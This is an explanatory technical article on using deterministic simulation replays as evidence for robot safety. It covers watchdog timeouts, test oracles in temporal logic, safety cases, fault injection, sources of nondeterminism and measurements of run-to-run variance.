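# Deterministic simulation replays as evidence of safe robot behaviour

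## Robot safety tests, replays and safety cases

A deterministic simulation replay is a test in which a robot's own software controls a simulated robot in a scripted situation. The tester fixes every input, so each run should end the same way. Developers use these tests to check whether a robot stops, waits, asks for help or refuses when something goes wrong, and they may later offer the results as evidence that the robot is safe.

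In one such test, a delivery robot drives down a corridor at 1 metre per second. It finds obstacles with a laser scanner, which sweeps a beam around the robot and measures the distance to whatever the beam hits. Twelve seconds into the run, the scanner stops sending data. At the same moment, the script moves a trolley out of a doorway one metre ahead, so no scan shows it. The test checks whether the robot stops before hitting the trolley.

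The answer depends on a loop that runs many times a second. The software reads the sensors, chooses a speed and direction, and sends a command to the wheels. The robot moves, and the next reading comes from a new position. If the scanner stops sending data, the software needs a rule for how long it may keep acting on old readings. *Collision Monitor Node*, a manual page for the open-source robot navigation package Nav2, describes such a rule. The software stops the robot if a sensor sends no new data within a set interval. The default is 2.0 seconds, but the example configuration shortens it to 0.2 seconds for the laser scanner. Setting the interval to zero turns the rule off.

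At 1 metre per second that setting decides the test. Suppose the brakes take off 1 metre per second of speed every second, so the robot needs half a metre to come to rest. With the 0.2-second interval it rolls 0.2 metres before it starts to brake and stops after 0.7 metres, short of the trolley. With the default it hits the trolley after one second, at full speed, while the software still counts the last scan as valid. (Even with the shorter interval this is no certified safety device. Nav2 points out that the function runs on an ordinary processor and offers no hard real-time safety certification.)

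A hazard is a condition that can lead to harm, in this case a moving robot whose scanner has failed. *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) describes a hazardous scenario by what the robot is doing, the state of its surroundings, and a decision. In the corridor, the robot is driving without a working scanner, a trolley stands ahead, and the software decides to carry on. The description includes the decision because braking in the same situation would avoid the harm.

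The robot should instead reach a safe state, a condition in which the risk it poses is acceptable in its current location. Standing still is acceptable in the corridor, but not on a railway crossing or across a fire exit during an alarm. According to Hawkins and colleagues, the right response depends on the system and its surroundings. For example, a submersible that has sunk below its permitted depth should rise, and a satellite that has lost contact with the ground should turn its panels to the sun and listen for commands.

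Simulation lets developers test a robot before it is finished, try rare or dangerous situations, and run many cases cheaply. For example, they can test a blind robot hundreds of times without putting people or objects in its path. However, Hawkins and colleagues point out that every simulation is a model of the real world, and it can be hard to justify treating that model as representative.

Such a test follows a scenario, which is a sequence of scenes linked by actions and events. Each scene is a snapshot of the surroundings and everyone in them. Deliberately cutting off the scanner's data is a form of fault injection, but injected faults can also be subtler. The software library in *Scenario Execution for Robotics* (2024) uses a small program to intercept the laser scans and add noise or randomly drop some of the readings. *Failing Gracefully* (2026) distinguishes sudden failures from those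 that develop over time, such as a slow drift in a sensor's calibration.

A test can include random faults and still be repeatable. A computer's random numbers normally come from a formula that starts from a number called the seed, and the same seed gives the same sequence. With the seed fixed, the program drops the same readings in every run.

Each run leaves a trace, the time-ordered record of states, inputs, decisions and actions. The tester then applies a rule, called the oracle, to the trace to judge whether the run was safe. For the corridor, the oracle might fail any run in which the robot touches the trolley or rolls more than 0.9 metres after its last scan. A robot can easily satisfy an oracle without being useful, for example by never leaving its charging dock. So the tester also needs a run with a working scanner and a clear corridor, in which refusing to move counts as a failure.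 Refusing or delaying an action that would have been safe and permitted is called overblocking.

### Three things called replay

Engineers use the word "replay" for at least three procedures, which support different conclusions. *NovaFabric* (Seyedkazemi Ardebili, 2026), a paper on recording the runs of AI agents, calls the word overloaded and separates two of its senses. In software testing, replay usually means re-execution. The tester gives recorded inputs or a saved state to live software, whose outputs may differ from the original ones unless someone has controlled the sources of randomness. In an investigation, replay can mean reconstructing a past run from stored records. Robotics also needs to distinguish re-execution in which the test environment can react to the robot from re-execution in which it cannot.

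In a deterministic replay, the robot's software runs live and a simulator responds to what it does. If a new version of the software brakes earlier, the simulated robot stops earlier and takes its next scan from a different spot. Engineers call this a closed loop. The following sections are mainly about this kind of replay.

In a log replay, the tester feeds recorded sensor data or recorded movements back into the test. With recorded sensor data the loop is usually open, so even if the new software orders a stop, the recording continues past the trolley. *Replayable Financial Agents* (2026) describes the same problem for AI agents that use software tools, where a fixed list of responses is not enough once the agent makes a request that was not recorded. Some log replays leave the software a limited choice. In *EmbodiedIntentBench* (2026), a benchmark for mobile robot missions, the recording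 is fixed, but the decisions of the software under test determine which recorded observations it processes.

The auditing tool in *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy* (2026) rebuilds a simulated scene and applies the stored motor commands from the first step. It recomputes the physics but takes the robot's decisions from the recording. This is a good way to check a simulator, but it does not test how the robot makes decisions.

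A reconstruction shows what happened in a run without repeating its decisions or movements. The forensic mode of *NovaFabric* uses the stored trace to show what happened and when, without executing any software from the original run. The robot laboratory in *Open, Reproducible and Trustworthy Robot-Based Experiments with Virtual Labs* (2025) stores the data needed for a robotic version, including a timeline of what the robot's software represented as true, its sensor data and its actions. A reconstruction of the corridor run could show exactly why the robot hit the trolley, but not what the repaired software would do.

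Replays commonly mix stored and live parts. Seyedkazemi Ardebili also describes a "mocked" mode, which reruns the application but takes every language model answer from storage. If a robot relied on such a model to choose its next action, a mocked replay would test the code around the model but not the model itself. *CoreSense* (Li, 2026), a study of robot decisions under conflicting evidence, uses "offline observation replay" for an experiment on stored camera frames and "deterministic replay" for decision rules that give identical output files when rerun. No robot moves in either case. Knowing which parts ran live therefore helps in interpreting any replay result.

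### Why developers want the same answer twice

Chance, Ghobrial and colleagues (2021), in *On Determinism of Game Engines used for Simulation-based Autonomous Vehicle Verification*, define a deterministic simulation as one that always produces the same result from the same history of states and actions. The most immediate benefit is in debugging. If the robot hits the trolley in one out of twenty runs of a nondeterministic simulation, an engineer may spend a day trying to reproduce the failure. With a deterministic simulation, the engineer can replay the failed run and pause it at 12.1 seconds to inspect it.

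The gain is larger when someone has to check a repair. Suppose a failure appears in 5% of runs of a nondeterministic simulation, and ten runs in a row pass after a change to the code. This would happen about 60% of the time even if the change had done nothing. In a deterministic replay, the old version fails every time, so a single pass by the new version shows that the change altered the outcome of that scenario.

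An outside reviewer who has the script, the seed, the software and the oracle can also rerun the test instead of relying on the developer's log. Chance and colleagues add that unstable results can lead to false confidence in the system under test. This risk matters for driving simulators because many are built on game engines, whose designers put speed and smooth play ahead of exact repetition.

Setting a seed does not by itself make a simulation deterministic. *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy* reports that one version of a popular set of simulated robot-arm tasks places its fixtures with an unseeded random generator, so the same seed can produce different scenes. Determinism also requires controlling clocks and the order in which programs run.

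Repeating a deterministic test a thousand times gives no more information about the robot than running it once. To learn more, the tester has to change something, such as the speed, the moment of failure or the position of the trolley.

### Repeatability and validity

A test can be repeatable without being valid. It is repeatable if running it again gives the same result, and valid if that result holds for the physical robot in the respect claimed.

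In the corridor example, the simulated robot stops after 0.7 metres in every run. A real robot carrying a full load of parcels over a polished floor might brake only half as hard. It would roll 0.2 metres before braking and 1 metre afterwards, so it would need 1.2 metres to stop and would hit the trolley. The replays all gave the same stopping distance, but it was 0.5 metres too short for the real robot.

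Chance and colleagues describe the same distinction as one between precision and accuracy. Precision depends on how much results vary over repeated runs. They measure this variation in the paths of vehicles and pedestrians and call it simulation variance. Accuracy depends on how far the average result is from a reference value, which for a driving simulation may come from the real world. They accept that a simulator with some variance can still be good enough if it stays within a stated tolerance.

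If a robot needs 1.2 metres to stop, a simulator whose results scatter by a centimetre around that distance would be a far better guide than one that returns exactly 0.7 metres every time.

How closely a simulation must match reality depends on the claim it supports. University of York's *Using simulation*, a guidance page on assuring robots and autonomous systems, calls for a match that is sufficient for the simulation's use. To simulate sensing, developers need to match raw sensor data and the effects of the environment closely, but they don't need a detailed model of how the vehicle moves. The corridor test needs nearly the opposite, because the scanner sends no data during the part that matters. The simulator therefore has to model the brakes, the floor and the delay between command and wheel accurately.

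A replay also has to simulate the right kind of failure. Nav2's rule depends on new data failing to arrive. A real scanner, or the program that reads it, might instead keep sending its last good scan with a new timestamp, so the timer would never run out and the robot would keep driving. That robot would pass every replay that tests only what happens when the scanner's data stops.

*EmbodiedIntentBench* states that its checks establish "replay consistency" and does not count repeated executions as independent robot deployments.

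### A safety case in miniature

Developers who want to use a replay as evidence have to say what claim it supports, and they do so in a safety case. Hawkins and colleagues use a common definition, under which a safety case sets out in an organised way, and backs with evidence, why a system is safe for one particular use in one particular setting. Its basic parts are a claim, the evidence, and an argument that connects them.

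Suppose the developers of the delivery robot fit stronger brakes. They might claim that the robot, at up to 1 metre per second in dry, level corridors, stops within 0.9 metres of its last scan whenever the scanner stops sending data. Their evidence is that the stop command always comes within 0.25 seconds of the last scan in replays with different speeds and moments of failure, and that the robot never needs more than 0.6 metres to brake in trials on the real floor with a full load. They argue that the robot therefore travels at most 0.25 metres before the command and 0.6 metres after it, for a total of 0.85 metres.

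In this invented example, the replays support only the part of the claim about the timing of a software decision, and physical trials cover the braking. The safety case must still show that the software reacts as quickly on the robot's own computer as it did in the simulation, and that the wheels respond promptly to the command.

The words "dry, level corridors" specify the operating domain, which is the set of places, conditions and tasks for which the developers claim safety. A corridor that a cleaner has just wet-mopped is outside that domain.

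A reviewer will look for defeaters, which are specific reasons why a claim might be false or its evidence insufficient. For example, the scanner might keep repeating its last scan. The developers can inject this fault in a new replay and change the software if the robot fails, or they can narrow the claim to scanners that stop sending data. Published safety cases use more elaborate argument patterns, but they have the same basic parts.

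### Sensor loss, conflicting information and missing authorization

The corridor test is a case of sensor loss, in which the robot has less information than it needs. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a catalogue of faults in the sensors that observe a vehicle's surroundings, lists vibration as one cause, since it can loosen a connector and interrupt the power or data line. Software can often detect this kind of loss with a simple timer.

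Timestamps cannot resolve a conflict between two fresh readings. For example, the same robot may face a glass door. Its laser scanner reports a clear path because the beam passes through the glass, while an ultrasonic sensor reports an obstacle half a metre away. Both readings are fresh and both sensors work as designed. Li defines a conflict as two claims about the same property, with overlapping scope, that give it incompatible values. The decision rules in *CoreSense* then allow four responses: proceed, observe again, abstain, or escalate. The system observes again if evidence is old or incomplete, and abstains or escalates if an unresolved conflict has serious consequences. A test of such rules has to count unnecessary stops as well as unsafe decisions to proceed, because a robot that stops whenever its sensors disagree will do little useful work.

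A robot may perceive its surroundings correctly and still lack authorization to act. *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots* (Sinha, Dixit and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of turning off a building's electricity, which is safe only during scheduled maintenance. One way to enforce such a limit is a gate, a software check that allows, delays or refuses an action before the robot carries it out. *Harnessing Embodied Agents* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) bases its design on having the agent propose an action and a separate layer determine whether, when and how it may go ahead.

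An oracle that checks authorization needs more than physical data. Positions and speeds are enough for the trolley case, but they don't help with the electricity case, because the robot's arm makes the same movement on the day of the maintenance as on the day before, and only the schedule shows whether the action is permitted. The replay also has to use the real site's permissions. Qin and colleagues note that an action acceptable in simulation may need approval in a space that people share with the robot, so a replay that loads the simulator's looser permissions would test the gate against the wrong rules.

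## How a deterministic replay test is built

A developer builds a replay test by turning a worry about the robot into a scripted run that other people can repeat and a program, called the oracle, can judge. The developer starts with the hazard because it determines what the script must contain and what the oracle must check.

### From a hazard to a time limit

Ribeiro, Almeida and colleagues, in *Engineering safe robotics software from simulation models via RoboSim*, split a hazard into a source of harm, an event that releases it, and the people or property in danger. In their example, the source of harm is a firefighting drone with its propellers turning, the event is the loss of its radio link, and the people below are in danger. The requirement follows from what the drone must do to keep the event from harming anyone. It must notice that the link is gone and move to a safe state after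 a set time. For instance, a drone might fly back to its base after 60 seconds without a command.

The safety software checks the bits arriving over the link against a known, alternating pattern. A receiver stuck on one value would fail this check, but a simple timer that only waits for silence would not detect the fault.

The same method works for a robot on wheels. In this constructed example, a robot is driving at 1.2 metres per second when its laser scanner stops sending data. Just afterwards, a person steps into its path, 1.5 metres ahead of where the robot was at the last scan. A watchdog, a timer that reacts when data stop arriving, applies the brakes 0.3 seconds after the last scan. The brakes slow the robot by 1.5 metres per second every second.

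Before braking, the robot rolls 1.2 × 0.3 = 0.36 metres. Braking from speed v at a constant rate a takes v²/2a, which is 1.2²/(2 × 1.5) = 0.48 metres. The robot stops after 0.84 metres, with 0.66 metres to spare. For any other watchdog delay T, it stops in time if

1.2 T + 0.48 < 1.5, which means T < 0.85 seconds.

| Delay before braking | Distance needed to stop | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 s | 0.84 m | Stops 0.66 m short of the person |
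| 0.85 s | 1.50 m | Comes to rest just as it touches the person |
| 0.9 s | 1.56 m | Hits the person at about 0.4 m/s |
| 2.0 s (the default in Nav2) | 2.88 m | Hits the person at full speed, before braking |

The calculation also shows which values to test. At 0.3 seconds the robot has so much room that even a large error in the simulator might not change the result. Runs at 0.8 and 0.9 seconds are on either side of the limit, so they should give opposite results. If both pass, the simulator or the oracle is faulty.

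### The script and the starting state

A script has to specify every detail of the test. In *Replicable Simulation-Based Robot Validation through Provenance*, Ortega, Wiest and colleagues (2026) show one way to do this, with a small wheeled robot that uses Nav2 to drive to a goal in simulation. One file describes the building, and their software generates both the simulator's 3D model and the robot's map from it. Another file describes the task, and a third lists what should vary between tests, such as start and goal positions, obstacles, sensor noise and lost messages. The software then combines them into one concrete file per test that fixes every value, including the random seeds. This concrete file is the one to keep and rerun, because the general files leave some values unspecified.

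The concrete file for the stopping test would contain the corridor, the robot's starting position and speed, the time of the last scan, and where and when the person appears. The run that checks for overblocking, with a working scanner and nobody in the corridor, gets its own concrete file.

The starting state includes positions, speeds, the value of the watchdog's timer and the memory of every other program on the robot. *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy* shows that a saved state can miss part of this. Its auditing tool has to start every replay from the first step, because the physics engine PhysX cannot exactly restore a saved state once objects touch. Trajectories that start from such a saved state drift by millimetres to centimetres.

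Even a replay from the first step needed more data than recording the motors could provide. In some benchmarks, code outside the physics engine changes the simulated world between steps, for example by setting the angle of a door, so the tool records those changes and writes them back. It also records and restores the solver's "warm start", the initial guess from which the engine calculates contact forces. One benchmark's success check also uses how far the software had told the gripper to open, which is not a physical quantity in the simulation.

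### Fixing everything that can change the result

A run can be written as a function:

τ = Run(x₀, P, u, f, s)

Here x₀ is the initial state of the robot and its surroundings. P is the software, including the simulator and all settings. The scripted inputs u include the robot's goal and the person's movements, f is the fault schedule, and s is the set of seeds. The result τ is the trace. The test is deterministic if the same five arguments always give the same trace.

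*Agentic Configuration Management (ACM)* (2026), a paper on software agents, proves a similar result, that replaying a record of events has only one possible outcome. The proof assumes a fixed initial state, identical events in the same order, and a replay step that gives exactly one result for each state and event. The argument is by induction. There is only one possible state before the first event, and if the first k events lead to a single state, event k + 1 leads from there to a single next state.

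This proof assumes that the formula includes every input that affects a run. On an ordinary computer, a run also depends on things outside the formula, such as how busy the processor is. The tester has to find these inputs and hold them constant.

The robot's software has to read the time from the simulator. Suppose the watchdog reads the computer's own clock instead, and the simulator runs at a third of real speed. After 0.3 real seconds, only 0.1 seconds have passed in the simulated corridor, so the robot brakes far too early. On a faster computer, it would brake later in simulated time.

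Ribeiro and colleagues run the software in cycles. In each cycle it reads the sensors, computes and writes its commands, all in zero simulated time, and then the clock advances by a fixed period. With a period of 0.05 seconds, the watchdog may act up to 0.05 seconds late, so it must be set below 0.80 seconds to keep the brake command within the 0.85-second limit. Zero computing time is an idealisation. Ribeiro and colleagues point out that the real code has to finish within its cycle, and that showing this takes a separate analysis of its longest possible running time.

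A physics simulator calculates motion in small time steps. A crude simulator might hold the speed constant during each step and reduce it at the end. With steps of 0.1 seconds, this would give the robot a braking distance of 0.54 metres instead of 0.48. Every rerun with the same step would repeat the error, but a different step would change the result, so changing the time step creates a new test.

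Two events can have the same simulated time, and the result can then depend on which one the software handles first. If a scan arrives just as the watchdog timer expires, handling the scan first resets the timer and the robot drives on, but handling the expiry first makes the robot brake. *SenWorld* (2026), a simulator that generates evaluation data, settles such ties by the type of event and then by its identification number.

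*Scenario-based System Testing for Distributed Robotics Applications* (Peleska, Brüning and colleagues, 2026) describes a test platform that coordinates several programs that exchange messages over a network. At each tick of a shared clock, every program takes a snapshot of the messages it has received and works only from that snapshot, so the order in which messages arrive within a tick makes no difference. A message that arrives after the snapshot has to wait for the next tick, so the network must also be fast enough to deliver messages in time. Peleska and colleagues put the network delay below 2 milliseconds.

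A single seed is enough for a whole simulation, but a single random number generator can cause problems. If a new version of the robot's software draws one additional random number, every later draw shifts, which changes the sensor noise. *S5-HES Agent* (2026), a smart-home simulator, avoids this kind of interference by deriving a separate generator for each part of the simulation from one seed.

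An exact replay requires the same simulator version as well as the same seed. A computer rounds after each arithmetic operation, so adding the same three numbers in a different order can change the last digit. According to the documentation for Gymnasium, a software library for training and testing control programs, the physics engine MuJoCo behaves slightly differently from one version to the next for this reason.

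**Outside services.** The seed does not control a language model that the robot consults on a remote server. *SenWorld* lists the model's version, its sampling, repeated requests and the behaviour of the service as sources of variation that its own seed does not control. The usual remedy is a mocked replay, which uses stored answers from the model. *The Log is the Agent* (2026), a paper on software agents, files each answer under a hash of the complete request, which is a short fingerprint calculated from the request's data. Almost any change to the request changes the hash, so a replay gets the stored answer only if it makes exactly the same request.

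### Injecting the fault and checking that it happened

The simplest fault schedule uses a fixed time, such as "no scans after 10.0 seconds". In a closed loop, however, this may put different software versions in different situations. If a new version accelerates more gently, the robot will be further back after ten seconds, and the person may appear 2 metres ahead instead of 1.5. To compare versions fairly, the script can use a condition instead of a fixed time. For example, the scanner sends its last scan when the front of the robot passes the 6-metre mark, and the person appears at 7.5 metres.

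*BT-Agent* (2026), a study of AI agents that control robots, introduces faults at particular agent calls, such as a command to drive somewhere. The robot may receive an old position or none, run out of time, or stop short of its target. Some faults return an error, while others report success although the robot hasn't finished, which tests whether the agent checks the result itself. The study also runs the same tasks with the same agent settings and no faults, as a baseline for comparing failures.

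A fault of this kind occurs only if the agent makes the call. If it never does, the robot may finish the task normally, and the run looks like a pass. A mistake in a script can have the same effect, such as cutting off a scanner topic that the robot doesn't use. *EAST* (Tian, Li and colleagues, 2026) therefore checks that the requested fault occurred before assessing the robot's response.

The rover test by Peleska and colleagues shows what such a check needs. Three simulated rovers have to fetch three items from a field with exclusion zones, which represent dangers such as cliff edges. Five seconds into the run, the script freezes the satellite position that Rover 3 receives, while the test program keeps tracking the rover's true position. Rover 3 is heading for an item at coordinates (5, 7), and there is an exclusion zone at (5, 4).

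At the moment of injection, the log records both the true and the reported position as (5, 1). That entry alone does not show that the fault worked, because a healthy receiver would have produced the same numbers. The log then repeats (5, 1) three times at half-second intervals. In the next entry the position jumps to (5, 4), inside the exclusion zone, and the rover is out of action. The jump shows that the rover had kept moving while its reported position stayed the same. A trace that recorded both positions at every tick would have shown this directly.

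In the stopping test, the trace should show that the robot was travelling at 1.2 metres per second at the last scan, that no later scan reached its software, and that the person appeared after the last scan, 1.5 metres from the robot. If any of these is false, the run is invalid and counts as neither a pass nor a failure, and the tester has to repair the script.

### Writing the oracle

An oracle is easier to check and reuse if its rules are written in a precise notation. Peleska and colleagues use linear temporal logic, which describes how a series of states may develop. G means "at every moment from now on", F means "at some moment from now on", and U means "until". The usual logical signs are ∧ for "and", ∨ for "or", ¬ for "not" and ⇒ for "if … then".

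One of their rules applies to a rover on its way to its destination. With shortened names, it reads:

F( inZone ∨ stuck ∨ broken ∨ newCommand ∨ (nearTarget ∧ reportsArrival) )

Under the rule, the rover must at some moment enter an exclusion zone, get stuck, break down, receive a different command, or be near its target and report that it has arrived. A program checks the rule with an automaton, a set of states with conditions for moving from one to the next. At each tick, the program follows every move that the current snapshot allows. If no state is left, the run has broken the rule. The end of the test serves as the deadline, since "at some moment" could otherwise be put off forever.

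This rule passed when Rover 3 drove into the exclusion zone, as did the rules for picking up the item and for returning. Peleska and colleagues treat the result as correct, because another rover took over the task and the mission allowed for the loss of one rover in three. That is reasonable for a mission where losses are expected, but the three passes are not evidence that a rover stays out of danger, because the rule for the approach counts driving into an exclusion zone as an acceptable ending. A test of the rover's own safety would need a different rule, G(¬inZone), which means "the rover is never in an exclusion zone".

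They also checked that their rule for the whole mission could fail a run, since a rule that passed every run would be useless. The rule requires enough rovers to reach the items before a deadline. The test passed with the items 15 steps away and 20 seconds allowed. It failed when they cut the time to 10 seconds, and when they kept the 20 seconds but placed the items 25 steps away.

For the constructed stopping test, the oracle needs two rules:

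G( gap > 0 )

G( age ≥ 0.85 s ⇒ braking )

The gap is the distance between the robot and the person once the person has appeared, and the age is the time since the last scan. "Braking" includes holding the brakes on when the robot has stopped. The run passes both rules with the 0.3-second watchdog. With a 0.9-second watchdog, it breaks the braking rule 0.85 seconds after the last scan and the gap rule about 0.57 seconds later, when the robot hits the person.

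Either rule alone would miss some faults. If the person stood 2 metres away, the robot with the slow watchdog would stop in time and satisfy the rule on the gap, although its software was still too slow for the original case. If the robot had weak brakes, the brake command would come in time but the robot would still hit the person.

Both quantities have to come from the simulator's true state. A robot with a frozen position sensor could calculate a safe gap right up to the collision, and a scanner that repeats an old scan with a new timestamp would keep the apparent age close to zero.

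The run that checks for overblocking needs its own rule:

¬watchdogStop U atGoal

The watchdog must not stop the robot before it reaches its goal, and the robot must reach the goal before the test ends.

### Linking each result to its inputs

To rerun the test, someone needs the oracle and all five arguments of the run function. The oracle needs its own version number because changing one of its rules can turn a failure into a pass without changing the trace.

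Ortega and colleagues store these connections as provenance, a record of where each file came from and what produced it. They use an existing standard, PROV, which distinguishes entities, activities and agents. A scenario file or a recording is an entity, a test run is an activity, and a person, a program or the robot can be an agent. Named links record that a test run used a particular concrete scenario and robot configuration and generated a particular recording. They also record that the concrete scenario came from a floor plan, a task description and a file of variations.

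Because the links are machine-readable, a reviewer can start from a failed run and query for every file that went into it. Ortega and colleagues demonstrate one query that lists each scenario's input files and another that calculates its failure rate.

Their own data show why this is useful. They ran 400 configurations ten times each, and 290 of the 4,000 runs failed. Eighty of those failures came from eight configurations in which the robot started too close to a wall and could not get going. These were mistakes in the test set-up, and counting them against the robot's navigation would have been misleading. In two other configurations, the robot hit an obstacle at an intersection in 19 of 20 runs although it had enough room to pass. That looks like a real weakness in the navigation. (The twentieth run is a reminder that good records do not make a simulation deterministic.)

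Such records can easily omit default settings. Ortega and colleagues note that some values are implicit and that a tool has to extract them. In the stopping test, a configuration file that doesn't mention the watchdog would leave out the number that determines the result.

Ortega and colleagues derive each run's identifier from the run's place in a standard folder structure, which makes the run easy to find, but the identifier stays the same if someone edits a file in that folder. *S5-HES Agent* instead calculates a hash from the seed, the parameters and the software version, so changing any of them produces a new identifier.

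### When two runs count as the same

After a rerun, the tester checks whether it matched the original. The strictest test compares the position and speed of every object at every physics step, down to the last bit. *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy* relies on this kind of equality to find out why objects fly off implausibly in simulation. Its tool replays a run and changes one physics setting 0.1 seconds before the object flies off. Since everything up to the change is identical to the recording, any later difference must come from the new setting. However, this test counts a difference in the last digit of one number as a mismatch, even if it has no effect on safety.

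A less strict method compares only the log of events. Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026), in *Bounded-Fidelity Sim-as-Demo-Stage*, apply it to a simulated robot arm that moves a cup, with a software gate that approves each action. They write the log in a standard format, leave out the computer's clock times and calculate a hash of the result. If two hashes are equal, the logs are the same for all practical purposes. All 1,000 replays gave the same hash, and a later set of runs matched across two operating systems.

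Qin and colleagues achieved this by attaching the cup to the gripper while the arm carried it, instead of simulating the grip. With the grip simulated, 1,000 replays produced 584 different hashes. They blame the calculation of contact forces, but that explanation is open to doubt because the guide to MuJoCo, the physics engine they used, describes its simulations as deterministic except for optional sensor noise. Qin and colleagues also warn against using the simplified version to test whether a real gripper would hold the cup. Equal hashes don't show that the gate made the right decisions either. They want a faulty gate to be "reliably" wrong so that people can find the fault.

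An event log can also hide differences that matter. When Qin and colleagues moved the moments of gripping and release by up to ten simulation steps, or 20 milliseconds, the hash did not change. They count this as robustness, which is correct for their purpose. But in the stopping test, a brake command that comes 20 milliseconds late lets the robot travel 2.4 centimetres further. The log for that test should therefore include the simulated time of each event and leave out only the real time at which the computer processed it.

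A hash mismatch shows that two runs differed, but not where they first differed. *The Log is the Agent* describes a strict mode that compares the new events with the recorded ones in order and stops at the first mismatch, so an engineer knows where to start looking.

The loosest comparison covers only the events and quantities that matter for safety, within a stated tolerance. *Open, Reproducible and Trustworthy Robot-Based Experiments with Virtual Labs* describes a similar way to check whether a laboratory robot carried out its task as expected, even if its exact movements varied slightly. For the stopping test, a tester might compare the time of the brake command and the final gap, and accept differences of up to 10 milliseconds and 2 centimetres.

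Whether that tolerance is acceptable depends on how far from the person the robot stops. With the 0.3-second watchdog it stops 66 centimetres away, so a difference of 2 centimetres doesn't matter. With a delay of 0.84 seconds it stops 1.2 centimetres away, so two runs could agree within the tolerance even though the robot stopped in time in one and hit the person in the other.

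## Experiments on whether replays repeat

A replay with the same script, seed and starting state should produce the same trace every time. In published experiments it often doesn't, and the differences can be large enough to change whether a simulated vehicle hits somebody. Many known causes are things the tester did not fix or record, such as the order in which the computer ran its programs.

### Where the differences come from

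Chance and colleagues argue that rounding errors alone do not make runs differ, although people often blame them. A computer stores most fractions inexactly, so a simulated position is usually slightly wrong. But a processor that follows the standard for floating-point arithmetic, the usual way of computing with fractions, makes the same rounding error whenever it repeats a calculation, so the position is wrong by the same amount every time.

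Because of rounding, changing the order of a calculation can change its result. In ordinary 64-bit arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 comes to 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) comes to 0.6. A program that always adds from left to right repeats exactly, but the total may vary between runs if the program splits a long sum among many processor cores and adds the partial results as they come in.

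Graphics processors (GPUs) do many calculations at once, and the order in which they add numbers can change between runs. TorchSim's *Reproducibility*, a manual page for molecular simulation software, lists this as a common reason why two runs from the same starting point differ. Robot simulations may have the same problem. KamatMayur (2024), in *Mujoco MJX stepping is not reproducible for some models*, reported that repeated runs always matched with the ordinary version of the physics engine MuJoCo and never with MJX, its GPU version. The report comes from one user and one computer and does not identify the cause.

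Repeatability also depends on what the scene contains. Isaac Lab's *Reproducibility and Determinism*, a manual page for NVIDIA's robot simulation software, says that rigid-body simulations give identical results on the same hardware and software version. It does not say this about cloth or soft bodies, so a team testing a laundry robot has less assurance that its replays will repeat than a team testing a delivery robot.

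A difference in the sixteenth digit sounds harmless, but MuJoCo's manual warns that any difference, however small, becomes significant as the simulation runs on, especially when objects touch. Roughly, a starting difference d₀ grows as

d(t) = d₀ e^(λt)

where λ is the Lyapunov exponent, a measure of how fast neighbouring paths separate. Suppose two runs differ by 10⁻¹⁶ metres and the difference grows tenfold every half second. After 6.5 seconds they are a millimetre apart, which can decide whether the edge of a cup catches on a tray or clears it.

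The operating system can introduce the first small difference. It selects which waiting thread (a part of a program that can run alongside others) runs next and on which core. If two threads have equal priority, it may run either first. Chance and colleagues mention a debugger called rr that avoids this problem by keeping all processes on a single core.

Messages between programs can also change order. Many robots use ROS 2, a set of software libraries that lets separate programs, called nodes, exchange messages. Suppose the navigation node sends the wheels a speed of 1.2 metres per second, a safety node sends a stop command at almost the same moment, and the wheels follow whichever message came last. The robot brakes if the stop command arrives second, but if it arrives first, the robot drives on until the next stop command. A delay of a tenth of a second takes it 12 centimetres further.

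*Analyzing the Impact of Simulation Fidelity on the Evaluation of Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports 30 runs of one driving simulation with identical settings, both with and without added sensor noise. The runs differed in both cases. The paper names two main causes. The ROS 2 nodes did not wait for each other, so varying computing times affected the result, and the solver inside the car's motion controller was non-deterministic. A perfect simulator would remove only the first cause, because the controller is part of the software under test.

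Driving simulators built on game engines can also have an unsteady time step. A game engine alternates between calculating the physics and drawing the picture, and to keep a game smooth on any computer, it often makes each physics step as long as the last picture took to draw. Steps are therefore longer on a busy computer. Suppose a script cuts off a robot's scanner at the 6-metre mark and the simulator checks the robot's position once per step. At 1.2 metres per second, the robot may be up to 1.2 centimetres past the mark with 10-millisecond steps, and up to 6 centimetres past it with 50-millisecond steps. A fixed step avoids this variation, but Chance and colleagues note that the picture can then lag behind the commands if the computer is too slow.

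A replay that starts in the middle of a recorded run can go wrong if solver state is missing. MuJoCo bases the warm start, its solver's first guess, on the accelerations from the previous step. According to the *Simulation* page of MuJoCo's manual, this guess normally has no perceptible effect on the answer, because the problem has only one best solution and the solver gets very close to it. But the tiny remaining difference grows, so a replay from saved positions and velocities without the warm start may look right at first and later drift away from the original.

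Finally, the robot's own software may make random choices. Many learned policies, which are neural networks that turn camera images and instructions into movements, calculate probabilities for different actions and draw one at random. *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy* compares new runs of a live policy with recorded ones only by their overall success rates, because the policy samples new actions each time. Valle, Ali and Arrieta (2026), in *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions*, describe a similar case in an elevator system. Its simulator is deterministic, but the control software assigns elevators with a genetic algorithm, a search method that uses random variation. The same passenger calls can therefore lead to different assignments. A fixed random seed can make such software repeat its choices, but the test then covers only one set of the choices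 it could make.

### How much the runs have varied

In 2021 Chance and colleagues repeated scenarios with cars and pedestrians in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator built on the game engine Unreal. They compared the position of each car or pedestrian in each run with its average position. They report the deviation, the square root of the simulation variance, which for n runs can be written as

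σ(t) = √( (1/n) Σ |pᵢ(t) − p̄(t)|² )

Here pᵢ(t) is the position in run i at time t, and p̄(t) is the average over all the runs.

The deviation between repeated runs in the CARLA simulator reached 59 centimetres. Chance and colleagues considered up to 1 centimetre acceptable for testing automated vehicles in a town. CARLA stayed within that limit only when the computer ran at 75% of its capacity or less and each run ended as soon as a vehicle hit something.

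Both conditions fit the causes described above. Threads are more likely to wait for each other on a busy computer, and small differences grow quickly after a contact such as a collision. A 59-centimetre deviation would also be serious for the robot in the earlier stopping test, which had 66 centimetres to spare. Ending a run at the first collision is fine if the test is only meant to detect whether one occurs, but it rules out checking whether a robot keeps pushing after hitting someone.

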